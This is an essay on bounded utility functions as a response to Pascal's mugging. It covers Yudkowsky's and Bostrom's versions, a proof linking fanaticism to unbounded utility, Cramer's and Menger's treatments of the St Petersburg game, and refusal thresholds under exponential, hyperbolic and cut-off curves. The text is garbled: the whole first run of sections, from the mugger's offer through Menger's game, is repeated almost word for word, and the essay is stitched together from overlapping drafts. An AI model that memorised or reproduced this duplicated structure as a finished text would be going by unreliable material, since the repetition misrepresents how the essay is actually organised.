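# Bounded utility functions as a defence against Pascal's mugging

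## The mugger's offer and the idea of a ceiling on utility

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for something small, such as the money in the agent's wallet, and promises something enormous in return. The agent thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But the stranger can always promise more, and if the value of a promise can grow without limit, then under the standard theory of rational choice the agent should hand over the money once the promise is large enough. Few people can believe that this is rational, but it is hard to say which part of the theory is wrong.

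One answer is to put a limit on utility. In this literature, utility means the number that a decision theory gives to an outcome, which need not match the welfare of any person in that outcome. A bounded utility function has a ceiling and a floor that no outcome can pass, however many days of life or happy people it contains. The ceiling limits how much utility any stranger can offer, so a small enough chance of even the best offer is worth less than a wallet. The idea is much older than the mugging. A Swiss mathematician applied it to a gambling puzzle in a 1728 letter, where he also raised the first objection to it.

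### Expected utility

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Expected utility theory ranks prospects by a weighted average: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the products, and prefer the prospect with the larger total. With p(o) for the probability of an outcome o and u(o) for its utility, the quantity to maximise is

EU = Σ p(o) × u(o)

*Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay on Utilitarianism.net, compares two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. If utility is just the number of lives saved, A has an expected utility of 1 and B has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. Maximising expected utility therefore means choosing B, even though B will probably save nobody.

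Many people would accept that. But the total stays the same if the probability shrinks and the number of lives grows to match. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people both also score 10. A donor who picks the last option lets a person die whom charity A would certainly have saved, and will almost surely save no one.

The sum depends on the assumption that ten times as many lives have ten times the utility. The rule for averaging doesn't require this. It specifies how to combine utilities with probabilities and appears to leave open how large the utilities can get, though some decision theorists hold that the axioms behind the rule already force a bound. A defence that bounds utility keeps the averaging but drops the assumption.

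### The mugging

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (October 2007). He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷ (about 7.6 trillion), and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all threes, about 7.6 trillion layers high. The number in the threat has one more arrow and is larger still.

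Yudkowsky had in mind a formal version of Occam's razor in which the probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Because a short program can specify a gigantic number, the stranger can add an arrow to the notation and vastly increase the number of victims while barely lowering the probability of the claim. Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence that followed such a rule strictly, without the human instinct to dismiss the stranger, and he said that he had no satisfactory solution.

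Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promise and gave it exact figures. In his dialogue, a mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley but finds that he has forgotten his gun. He offers instead to pay back double the wallet's value tomorrow, or even ten times its value, if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines, but grants a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal still refuses. He has 10 livres on him, and he thinks a return of 20,000 livres is far less likely than a return of 100 because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. As long as the offer is in cash, Pascal's credence falls as the promise grows, and he can keep refusing.

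The mugger then offers utility instead of money. Pascal admits that his utility function is unbounded and that he values 2,000 happy days of life exactly twice as much as 1,000. The mugger claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension that let him grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. When asked, he gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶, that the mugger has the powers and will also keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Because Pascal gives this probability before hearing the size of the promise, it can no longer fall as the promise grows.

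The rest is arithmetic. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, a quantity that Bostrom calls 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected value of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1 Util, which is the price of the wallet, so the deal would be fair. The mugger generously offers 1,000 quadrillion days:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 Utils

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. He wonders whether he might be confused about infinite values, as critics of his wager on the existence of God had suggested. The mugger assures him that his powers are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

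### Fanaticism and unbounded utility

What is wrong with Pascal, if anything is, is not peculiar to muggers. He is willing to trade a sure good for a minute chance of a greater one, at any odds, provided only that the greater good is great enough. Philosophers call this view fanaticism:

*For any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite good y such that getting y with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting x for sure.*

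"Nothing" here means that things stay as they are. Beckstead and Thomas (*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, 2023) prefer the name recklessness, because other authors have used "fanaticism" for several different things. They also give a short proof that an agent who maximises expected utility is fanatical if and only if its utility has no ceiling.

Let the outcome in which the agent gets nothing have utility 0, and suppose that utility has no ceiling. Then for any good x and any number n, some good y has more than n times the utility of x. Now take any probability p, however small, and let n = 1/p. The expected utility of getting y with probability p is p × u(y), which is more than p × (1/p) × u(x) = u(x). So the agent prefers a chance p of getting y to getting x for certain. Since this holds for any x and p, the agent is a fanatic.

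The converse also holds. Suppose the agent is a fanatic, take any good x and any number n above 1, and let p = 1/n. By the definition of fanaticism, there is some y for which p × u(y) > u(x), so u(y) > n × u(x). Since n can be arbitrarily large, utility has no ceiling.

Pascal's case is the first half of the proof with specific numbers. His p is 10⁻¹⁶, so n is 10¹⁶, and any promise of more than 10 quadrillion happy days outweighs the one day his wallet is worth.

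So anyone who wants to keep expected utility theory without being a fanatic must accept a ceiling on utility. A utility function that grows very slowly but without limit doesn't help, because the mugger can just name a bigger number. Beckstead and Thomas also describe the drawback of a ceiling, which they call timidity. For some payoffs, no increase in size can make up for a slight drop in probability.

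### Cramer's ceiling

The gambling puzzle goes back to Nicolas Bernoulli, a mathematician from Basel, who posed a version with dice to his colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713. Montmort saw no difficulty in it. Bernoulli replied that the usual algebra gave the player an expectation of −1/4 of a coin, an absurd result for a game the player always wins, and that adding the series term by term gave infinity.

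Gabriel Cramer, of Geneva, simplified the game in a letter of 21 May 1728, which Richard Pulskamp has translated in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 1 coin if heads comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The probabilities halve as the prizes double, so that every possible length of game adds the same amount to the expected payoff:

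½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This sum is infinite, although every prize is finite. A player who maximised expected winnings would pay any price for a ticket, but Cramer observed that nobody of good sense would give 20 coins for one. The game is now called the St Petersburg gamble, after the city whose academy published a famous paper on it in 1738.

Cramer's explanation was that mathematicians value money by its quantity and sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. The infinite total comes from the prodigious prizes due if heads first appears on, say, the hundredth toss, and to Cramer such a prize was worth no more than 10 or 20 million coins. He therefore counted every sum above 2²⁴ coins (16,777,216) as equal to 2²⁴. The first 24 terms stay as they were. From the 25th toss on, the prize stands still while its probability goes on halving:

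24 × ½ + (2²⁴/2²⁵ + 2²⁴/2²⁶ + 2²⁴/2²⁷ + …) = 12 + (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 12 + 1 = 13

The game is worth 13 coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that the same calculation works for any ceiling, because there are finitely many terms below the ceiling and those above it have a finite sum. With Cramer's prizes and a ceiling of 2ᵐ coins, the game is worth m/2 + 1 coins, so the exact height of the ceiling hardly matters. Even a ceiling of 2¹⁰⁰ coins, far more money than there has ever been, gives a price of only 51 coins.

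Cramer conceded that his assumption of a ceiling was "not exactly just", because 100 million coins do give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much. So he also tried assuming that the value of money grows with its square root, which made the game worth about 2.9 coins. Ten years later Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, proposed a logarithmic curve in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, translated in 1954). On his figures the game is worth 2 ducats to a man who owns nothing and about 6 to a man who owns 1,000.

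These two curves give sensible prices, and on both of them extra money always adds some utility. But both also rise without limit, though slowly, and for the next two centuries hardly anybody saw that this would be a problem.

### Menger's rebuilt game

The mathematician Karl Menger saw in a 1934 paper that if a flattening curve shrinks the utility of large prizes, one can enlarge the prizes until they make up for the flattening. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, sets out the construction for Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. A player with wealth W wins W × exp(2ⁿ) − W if heads first comes on toss n. This raises the player's wealth to W × exp(2ⁿ) and its logarithm by 2ⁿ. Each toss therefore contributes (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected gain in utility, and the total is again infinite.

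The same construction works for any unbounded utility function, not just the logarithm. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that if utility increases indefinitely with money, then for every n there is some amount of money with a utility of 2ⁿ, and a game that pays those amounts has infinite expected utility. The prizes need not be money either. Modern authors usually state the game with prizes of 2ⁿ units of utility and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, leave open what the prizes consist of. Only a ceiling on utility blocks the construction, because no prize can have a utility of 2ⁿ once 2ⁿ exceeds the ceiling.

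Economists took this as settled for decades, and Paul Samuelson called the paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism". Peters objects that Menger left out the price of the ticket. An agent with logarithmic utility and wealth W loses ln(W/(W − P)) in utility by paying a price P. This loss also becomes infinite as P approaches W, so an infinite expected gain does not show that the agent would pay any price to play. Peters also points out that the smallest prize in Menger's game is more than six times the player's wealth, so staking a fortune on it is less foolish than Menger supposed.

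These are fair points about the price of a ticket, but I do not think they make much difference to the case for a ceiling on utility.

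## The mugger's offer and the idea of a ceiling on utility

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for something small, such as the money in the agent's wallet, and promises something enormous in return. The agent thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But the stranger can always promise more, and if the value of what is promised can grow without limit, then under the standard theory of rational choice the agent should hand over the money once the promise is large enough. Few people can believe this is rational, but it is hard to say which part of the theory is wrong.

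One answer is to use a bounded utility function, which has a ceiling and a floor that no outcome can pass, however many days of life or happy people the outcome contains. Utility here means the number that a decision theory gives to an outcome, which need not match the welfare of any person in that outcome. The ceiling limits how much utility any stranger can offer, so a small enough chance of even the best offer is worth less than a wallet. A Swiss mathematician applied this idea to a gambling puzzle in 1728, long before Pascal's mugging was proposed, and raised the first objection to it in the same letter.

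### Expected utility

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Expected utility theory ranks prospects by a weighted average: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the products, and prefer the prospect with the larger total. With p(o) for the probability of an outcome o and u(o) for its utility, the quantity to maximise is

EU = Σ p(o) × u(o)

*Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay on Utilitarianism.net, compares two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. If utility is the number of lives saved, A has an expected utility of 1 and B has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. Maximising expected utility therefore means choosing B, even though it will probably save nobody.

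Many people would accept that much. But the expected number of lives saved stays the same if the probability shrinks and the number of lives at stake grows to match. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also gives 10 expected lives saved, and so does a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people. A donor who takes odds like those lets a person die whom charity A would certainly have saved, for a chance that will almost surely save no one.

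The calculation rests on the assumption that ten times as many lives have ten times the utility. The rule for averaging doesn't require this. It fixes how to combine utilities with probabilities, and on its face it leaves open how large the utilities can get, although some decision theorists hold that the axioms behind the rule already force a bound. Someone who defends against the mugger by bounding utility can therefore reject the assumption and still use the rule.

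### The mugging

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the number in the threat, is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes.

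Yudkowsky had in mind a formal version of Occam's razor in which the probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can specify a gigantic number, so the stranger can add an arrow to the notation and vastly increase the number of victims while barely lowering the probability. Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence that followed this rule to the letter and lacked the human instinct to dismiss the stranger. He said that he had no satisfactory solution.

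The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promise and gave it exact figures. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Pascal in a dark alley and offers him a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will return double its value tomorrow, or ten times its value. Pascal declines, but he grants a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal, who has 10 livres on him, still refuses. He thinks a return of 20,000 livres is far less likely than a return of 100, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. As long as the offer is in cash, Pascal is safe because his credence falls as the promise grows.

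The mugger then offers utility instead of money. Pascal admits that his utility function is unbounded and that he values 2,000 happy days of life exactly twice as much as 1,000. The mugger claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension that let him grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. The mugger asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will also keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal gives this probability before hearing the size of the promise, so he can no longer lower it as the promise grows.

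The rest is arithmetic. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, a quantity that Bostrom calls 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected value of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1 Util, which is the price of the wallet, so the deal would be fair. The mugger generously offers 1,000 quadrillion days:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 Utils

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. Critiques of his wager on the existence of God had led him to suspect that he might be confused about infinite values, and he wonders whether that is the problem here. The mugger assures him that the powers he claims are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

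### Fanaticism and unbounded utility

Pascal's trouble does not depend on muggers. He is willing to trade a sure good for a minute chance of a greater one, at any odds, provided only that the greater good is great enough. Philosophers call this view fanaticism:

*For any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite good y such that getting y with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting x for sure.*

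"Nothing" here means that things stay as they are. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prefer the term "recklessness" because other authors have used "fanaticism" for several different things. They also give a short proof that an agent who maximises expected utility is a fanatic if and only if its utility has no ceiling.

Let the outcome in which the agent gets nothing have utility 0, and suppose that utility has no ceiling. Then for any good x and any probability p, however small, some good y has more than 1/p times the utility of x. A gamble that gives y with probability p and otherwise nothing has expected utility p × u(y), which is more than u(x), the utility of getting x for certain. Since this holds for any x and p, an agent who maximises expected utility is a fanatic.

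The converse also holds. Suppose the agent is a fanatic. Take any good x and any number n above 1, and let p = 1/n. By the definition of fanaticism, there is some y for which p × u(y) is more than u(x), so u(y) is more than n times u(x). Since n can be arbitrarily large, utility has no ceiling.

Pascal's figures fit the proof. His p is 10⁻¹⁶, so n is 10¹⁶, and any promise of more than 10 quadrillion happy days outweighs the one day his wallet is worth.

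Anyone who wants to keep expected utility theory and avoid fanaticism must therefore accept a ceiling on utility. A utility function that grows very slowly but without limit is not enough, because the mugger can still succeed by naming a bigger number. A ceiling has a drawback that Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. For some payoffs, no increase in size can make up for a slight drop in probability.

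### Cramer's ceiling

The gambling puzzle goes back to Nicolas Bernoulli, a mathematician from Basel, who put a version with dice to his colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713. Montmort saw no difficulty in it. Bernoulli replied that the usual algebra gave the player an expectation of −1/4 of a coin, which is absurd for a game the player can only win, and that adding the series term by term gave infinity.

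Gabriel Cramer, of Geneva, simplified the game in a letter of 21 May 1728, which Richard Pulskamp has translated in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 1 coin if heads comes on the first toss, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The probabilities halve as the prizes double, so every possible length of game adds the same amount to the expected payoff:

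½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This sum is infinite, although every prize is finite. A player who maximised expected winnings would pay any price for a ticket, but Cramer observed that nobody of good sense would pay 20 coins for one. Decision theorists now call the game the St Petersburg gamble, after the city whose academy published a famous paper on it in 1738.

Cramer's explanation was that mathematicians value money by its quantity and sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. The infinite total comes from the prodigious prizes that fall due if heads first appears on, say, the hundredth toss, and to Cramer such a prize was worth no more than 10 or 20 million coins. He therefore counted every sum above 2²⁴ coins (16,777,216) as equal to 2²⁴. The first 24 terms stay as they were. From the 25th toss on, the prize stands still while its probability goes on halving:

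24 × ½ + (2²⁴/2²⁵ + 2²⁴/2²⁶ + 2²⁴/2²⁷ + …) = 12 + (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 12 + 1 = 13

The game is worth 13 coins. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, its value is finite under any ceiling, because there are finitely many terms below the ceiling and those above it add up to something finite. With Cramer's prizes and a ceiling of 2ᵐ coins, the game is worth m/2 + 1 coins, so the exact height of the ceiling hardly matters. Even with a ceiling of 2¹⁰⁰ coins, far more money than has ever existed, the game is worth only 51 coins.

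Cramer conceded that his assumption of a ceiling was "not exactly just", because 100 million coins do give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much. So he tried another curve, on which the value of money grows with its square root, and found that the game was worth about 2.9 coins. Ten years later Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, proposed a logarithmic curve in the St Petersburg paper, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954). He calculated that the game is worth 2 ducats to a man who owns nothing and about 6 to a man who owns 1,000.

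These curves give sensible prices, and extra money never becomes worthless on either of them. But both rise without limit, though slowly, and nearly two centuries later this turned out to be a serious flaw.

### Menger's rebuilt game

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger observed that if a flattening utility curve shrinks the value of large prizes, the prizes can be enlarged to make up for it. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, sets out the construction for Bernoulli's logarithm. A player with wealth W wins W × exp(2ⁿ) − W if heads first comes on toss n. This brings the player's wealth to W × exp(2ⁿ) and increases its logarithm by 2ⁿ. Each toss therefore contributes (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected gain in utility, so the total is again infinite.

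The same problem arises with any utility function that increases without limit as money increases, not only the logarithm, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951. For every n, some amount of money has a utility of 2ⁿ, and a game that pays those amounts has infinite expected utility. The prizes don't have to be money. Modern authors usually state the game with prizes of 2ⁿ units of utility and, like the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leave open what the prizes consist of. A ceiling on utility blocks the construction because no prize can have a utility of 2ⁿ once 2ⁿ exceeds the ceiling.

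Economists treated the result as settled for decades, and Paul Samuelson called Menger's paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism". Peters objects that Menger left out the price of the ticket. For an agent with logarithmic utility and wealth W, the loss from paying a price P is ln(W/(W − P)), which also becomes infinite as P approaches W. An infinite expected gain therefore does not show that the agent would pay any price, however high, to play. Peters also points out that the smallest prize in Menger's game is more than six times the player's wealth, so staking a fortune on it is less foolish than Menger supposed.

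Unbounded utility remains a problem even though these points about the price of a ticket are fair. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that one can leave out the price and compare the game with a sure sum of money instead. An agent with logarithmic utility who held a free ticket would refuse to swap it for any sum, however large, which is strange enough. The mugger also asks only for a wallet, so the infinite loss on which Peters relies does not arise.

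### The defence in one inequality

Write u₀ for the utility of the agent's situation if nothing comes of the promise. Whatever the stranger offers, its utility cannot be above the ceiling. So if the agent believes the promise with probability p,

value of the promise ≤ p × (ceiling − u₀)

With a ceiling on utility, the expected gain from paying is at most the probability that the mugger delivers multiplied by the distance from the agent's present utility to the ceiling. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the promise. If it is smaller than the cost of paying, the agent refuses, and the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Suppose Pascal's ceiling is a million Utils above his present position, equivalent to about 2,700 years of happy days at one Util per day. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, even the largest promise is worth at most 10⁻¹⁰ Utils to him, so he keeps his wallet. A floor on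 utility similarly limits the expected loss from a threat like Yudkowsky's.

Rival responses leave utility unbounded and change how probabilities are treated. One approach is to ignore probabilities that are small enough, as Nicolas Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The other is to lower credence in a promise at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

A ceiling protects the agent only if it is low enough. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that an agent with a very high ceiling would pay the mugger just as an agent with none would. By the inequality, Bostrom's Pascal can still lose his wallet if his ceiling is more than 10¹⁶ Utils away. The height of the ceiling matters much more here than in the St Petersburg gamble. Doubling Cramer's ceiling adds only half a coin to the price of his game, whereas doubling the distance to Pascal's ceiling doubles the most that a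 mugger can offer him, and so halves the lowest probability at which he might pay. Cramer expected no trouble in choosing the height. He told Nicolas Bernoulli that he had only to consult himself about how much wealth would be enough, while nobody could fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

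## Setting the height and the curve: which offers are refused

A utility ceiling of a million or a trillion units means nothing until someone defines the unit. Utility is like temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure with different zeros and different degrees. If an agent multiplies all its utilities by 1,000 and then adds 7 to each, its choices stay the same. *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, raises this point against the idea that preferences under uncertainty are only a ranking. Any stretching of the scale would preserve a ranking, but only a change of zero and unit preserves what utilities represent.

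Changing the zero and unit of a utility scale doesn't change the ratio between two differences in utility. Beckstead and Thomas define a ceiling using such ratios. Value is bounded above if there is some payoff x and some number n such that no payoff is more than n times as good as x. The payoff x is the reference good, and n is the height of the ceiling measured in units of x. Bostrom's dialogue uses one happy day as the reference good. For moral choices, it is convenient to use one life saved for certain. A ceiling of 10¹⁰ lives then means that nothing the agent could bring about is more than 10¹⁰ times as good as saving one person.

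### The refusal threshold

Suppose that the money in the agent's wallet would save s lives for sure if the agent gave it to a good charity. A mugger asks for the money and promises to save n lives with it, and the agent believes the promise with probability p. Write u(n) for the utility of saving n lives. If the mugger is lying, the money is gone and nobody is saved, which has utility u(0). Paying therefore has an expected utility of p × u(n) + (1 − p) × u(0), and giving to the charity has a utility of u(s). Subtracting u(0) from both, the agent refuses when

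p × [u(n) − u(0)] ≤ u(s) − u(0)

(An agent who is exactly indifferent is assumed to keep the money.) Since u(n) never passes the ceiling, the agent refuses every promise, whatever its size, if p is no higher than

p* = [u(s) − u(0)] / [ceiling − u(0)]

This is the refusal threshold, the highest probability at which the agent turns down a promise however large it is. If p is even slightly above p*, the agent will accept some sufficiently large promise, because u(n) can get arbitrarily close to the ceiling. The threshold does not depend on the unit or zero point of utility, because changing the unit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, and moving the zero point adds a constant that cancels in both differences.

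When s is 1, the threshold p* is one divided by the height of the ceiling in lives. Setting the ceiling at 10¹⁰ lives is therefore the same as refusing to give up one sure life for a chance of 10⁻¹⁰ or less of anything. Someone who doesn't know where their ceiling is can imagine the best possible outcome and ask how small a chance of it would be worth one certain death. The answer is p*, and its reciprocal is the height.

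The threshold p* also depends on how much money the mugger demands. If saving a life costs $5,000, then $5 buys a one in a thousand chance of saving somebody, so the threshold for a $5 mugging is a thousand times lower than for a $5,000 one. A floor on utility gives a similar threshold for threats. If people who already exist count towards the ceiling, p* also depends on how many of them there are. The calculations below count only the lives at stake in the choice.

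### Three curves

According to Kosonen, a curve that turns an unlimited total of welfare into a bounded utility must always rise, since more welfare is always better. It must also flatten, so that the utility added by each further unit of welfare shrinks towards zero. These additions must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and under Bernoulli's logarithm they shrink too slowly.

Two simple curves meet both conditions: the exponential, u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k), and the hyperbolic, u(n) = n/(n + k). A third option is a straight line that rises until k lives and is flat after that. All three start at 0 and have a ceiling of 1. The scale, k, is the number of lives at which the curve has bent markedly towards its ceiling.

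| Curve | Refusal threshold | Share of the ceiling reached at k lives | At 10k lives | At 100k lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−s/k) | 63% | 99.995% | almost exactly 100% |
| Hyperbolic | s/(s + k) | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Line cut off at k | s/k (for s up to k) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When s is small compared with k, the thresholds are all about s/k. With s = 1 and k = 10¹⁰, the cut-off line gives a threshold of exactly 1 in 10,000,000,000, the hyperbolic curve gives 1 in 10,000,000,001, and the exponential curve gives a number between these two. The curves therefore protect against muggers almost equally well, so protection is not a reason to choose one over another.

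The choice of k matters far more. Suppose the agent values the money the mugger wants as much as one life and puts the mugger's honesty at 10⁻¹⁶, as Bostrom's Pascal does. With k = 10¹⁰ the threshold is a million times higher than the agent's credence, and the agent refuses whatever the mugger promises. With k = 10²⁰ the threshold is about 10⁻²⁰, 10,000 times lower than the credence, and the agent pays once the promise passes about 10¹⁶ lives. The ceiling makes no practical difference in this second case, because the curve is still almost straight at 10¹⁶ lives. An agent with no ceiling, who values n lives at n times one life, would start to pay at the same point.

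Pascal measures utility in happy days, and he keeps his wallet if the ceiling on his utility is no higher than 10¹⁶ days. That is about 27 trillion years of happiness, some 2,000 times the present age of the universe, and many people would accept a lower ceiling on the value of one person's life. If utility is measured in lives instead, a ceiling of 10¹⁶ is about a million times the number of people alive today. Someone who hopes that humanity will settle other galaxies may well think that too low.

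### What the bend adds

On each of the three curves, k sets both the height of the ceiling and the place where the curve bends. The height, measured in the reference good, determines the threshold probability below which the agent refuses every offer, however much is promised. Above that threshold, the bend determines how large a promise must be before the agent accepts it.

For a given p above p*, the agent begins to pay when the promise is large enough to make the two sides of the inequality equal. That size is s/p on the cut-off line, −k × ln(1 − p*/p) on the exponential curve and k × p*/(p − p*) on the hyperbolic curve. The table gives these sizes as multiples of k, for a price that is small compared with k.

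| Credence in the promise | Cut-off line | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times p* | 0.0001k | 0.0001k | 0.0001k |
| 10 times p* | 0.1k | 0.11k | 0.11k |
| 2 times p* | 0.5k | 0.69k | k |
| 1.1 times p* | 0.91k | 2.4k | 10k |
| 1.01 times p* | 0.99k | 4.6k | 100k |

Far above the threshold, the shape of the curve is irrelevant. Close to it, the mugger has to promise the hyperbolic agent many times more than the others, because the hyperbolic curve approaches its ceiling so slowly. None of the agents pays for a promise smaller than s/p, the point at which an agent with an unbounded, linear utility function would pay. This holds for any curve that only ever flattens, because flattening never makes an agent more willing to pay than a straight line would.

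A curve with a second parameter makes it possible to set the height and the bend separately. One example is

u(n) = 1 − (1 + n/k)^(−a)

With a = 1 this is the hyperbolic curve. For small prices its threshold is about a × s/k, so lowering a and k in the same proportion leaves the threshold unchanged but makes the curve bend sooner. For example, an agent with a = 1 and k = 10¹⁰ and an agent with a = 0.01 and k = 10⁸ both have a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ at a price of one life, and both refuse a mugger whose claim they give a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. But if they are offered a chance of 10⁻⁹, ten times the threshold, the first agent accepts once 1.1 billion lives are at stake, while the second accepts only once nearly 4 trillion are. An agent's ceiling doesn't reveal this difference, so anyone judging a proposed bound should ask for the whole curve.

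The bend also determines how soon larger numbers stop mattering. Suppose an agent can either save 10k lives for sure or take a gamble that will probably save 100k but otherwise saves nobody. The agent will accept up to an 8% risk of saving nobody on the hyperbolic curve, about 0.005% on the exponential curve, and no risk on the cut-off line.

The cut-off line has a worse fault. Once k lives are safe, an agent with this curve is indifferent between saving k and saving ten times as many at no extra cost or risk. This breaks Kosonen's first condition, that more welfare is always better. People sometimes object to bounded utility in general because an agent at its maximum would not care about anyone else. That objection holds for the cut-off line but not for the other two curves, where the agent never reaches the ceiling. That agent always saves the larger number when there is no risk, but it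 becomes less willing to gamble for more as it nears the ceiling.

### Too low or too high

Critics object most to the choice of height. One participant in the LessWrong thread saw no principled way to choose the bound, because a larger one makes the agent give in to more muggings and a smaller one makes it ignore "substantial chances of stupendous rewards". They called bounded utility an "uneasy compromise" between these two mistakes.

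A case from Beckstead and Thomas shows the drawback of a low ceiling. A raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and an alternative gives a 9.9% chance of saving some vastly larger number. If saving 1,000 lives already achieves 99% of the maximum utility, an agent will prefer the raffle or be indifferent, however large the other number is. This happens when k is about 217 or less on the exponential curve, about 10 or less on the hyperbolic curve, and about 1,010 or less on the cut-off line. Such an agent is safe from muggers, but it would give up a 9.9% chance of saving everyone on Earth for a 10% chance of saving a village. This looks like insensitivity to scale, and hardly anybody would defend a ceiling so low.

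Beckstead and Thomas argue that raising the ceiling shifts the problem without solving it. They change the raffle in steps. In the first step, the winning ticket saves 10,000 people instead of 1,000, but there is a 1% chance that the rescue mechanism partly fails and saves only 999. In the second step, it saves 100,000, or 998 if the mechanism fails. Each step multiplies the number saved when the mechanism works by ten and removes one life from an outcome with only a 0.1% chance. Every step looks like a clear improvement. After 1,000 steps, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody if the mechanism fails. If each step is an improvement, then the last raffle is better than the first, and the agent who preferred the first was wrong.

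An agent with a ceiling must reject one of the steps, and which one depends on the curve. With k = 10¹⁰, an agent with the cut-off line rejects the eighth step, from 10¹⁰ lives to 10¹¹, because the extra lives are worth nothing to it. An agent with the exponential curve rejects the tenth, from 10¹² to 10¹³, and one with the hyperbolic curve rejects the twentieth, from 10²² to 10²³. At that point the agent cares more about a one in a thousand chance of losing one life than about a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many.

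This preference is odd. How much it counts against a ceiling depends on how far one trusts intuitions about numbers like 10²². The steps look obviously right at 10,000 lives, and all three agents accept them there. A defender can reply that by the tenth step the case involves over a hundred times as many people as there are on Earth, and that the step seems obviously right because we carry over our intuition from the small cases. I find that reply more convincing for the hyperbolic curve than for the cut-off line, because an agent with the cut-off line rejects a step at quantities not far above the present population.

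At the other extreme, Kosonen considers the possibility that the universe can hold only a limited number of people. Utility could then rise in a straight line with the number of people and still be bounded. But that bound could be too high to give any practical protection, and Kosonen concludes that the bounds must not be very high or very low to give intuitively adequate answers.

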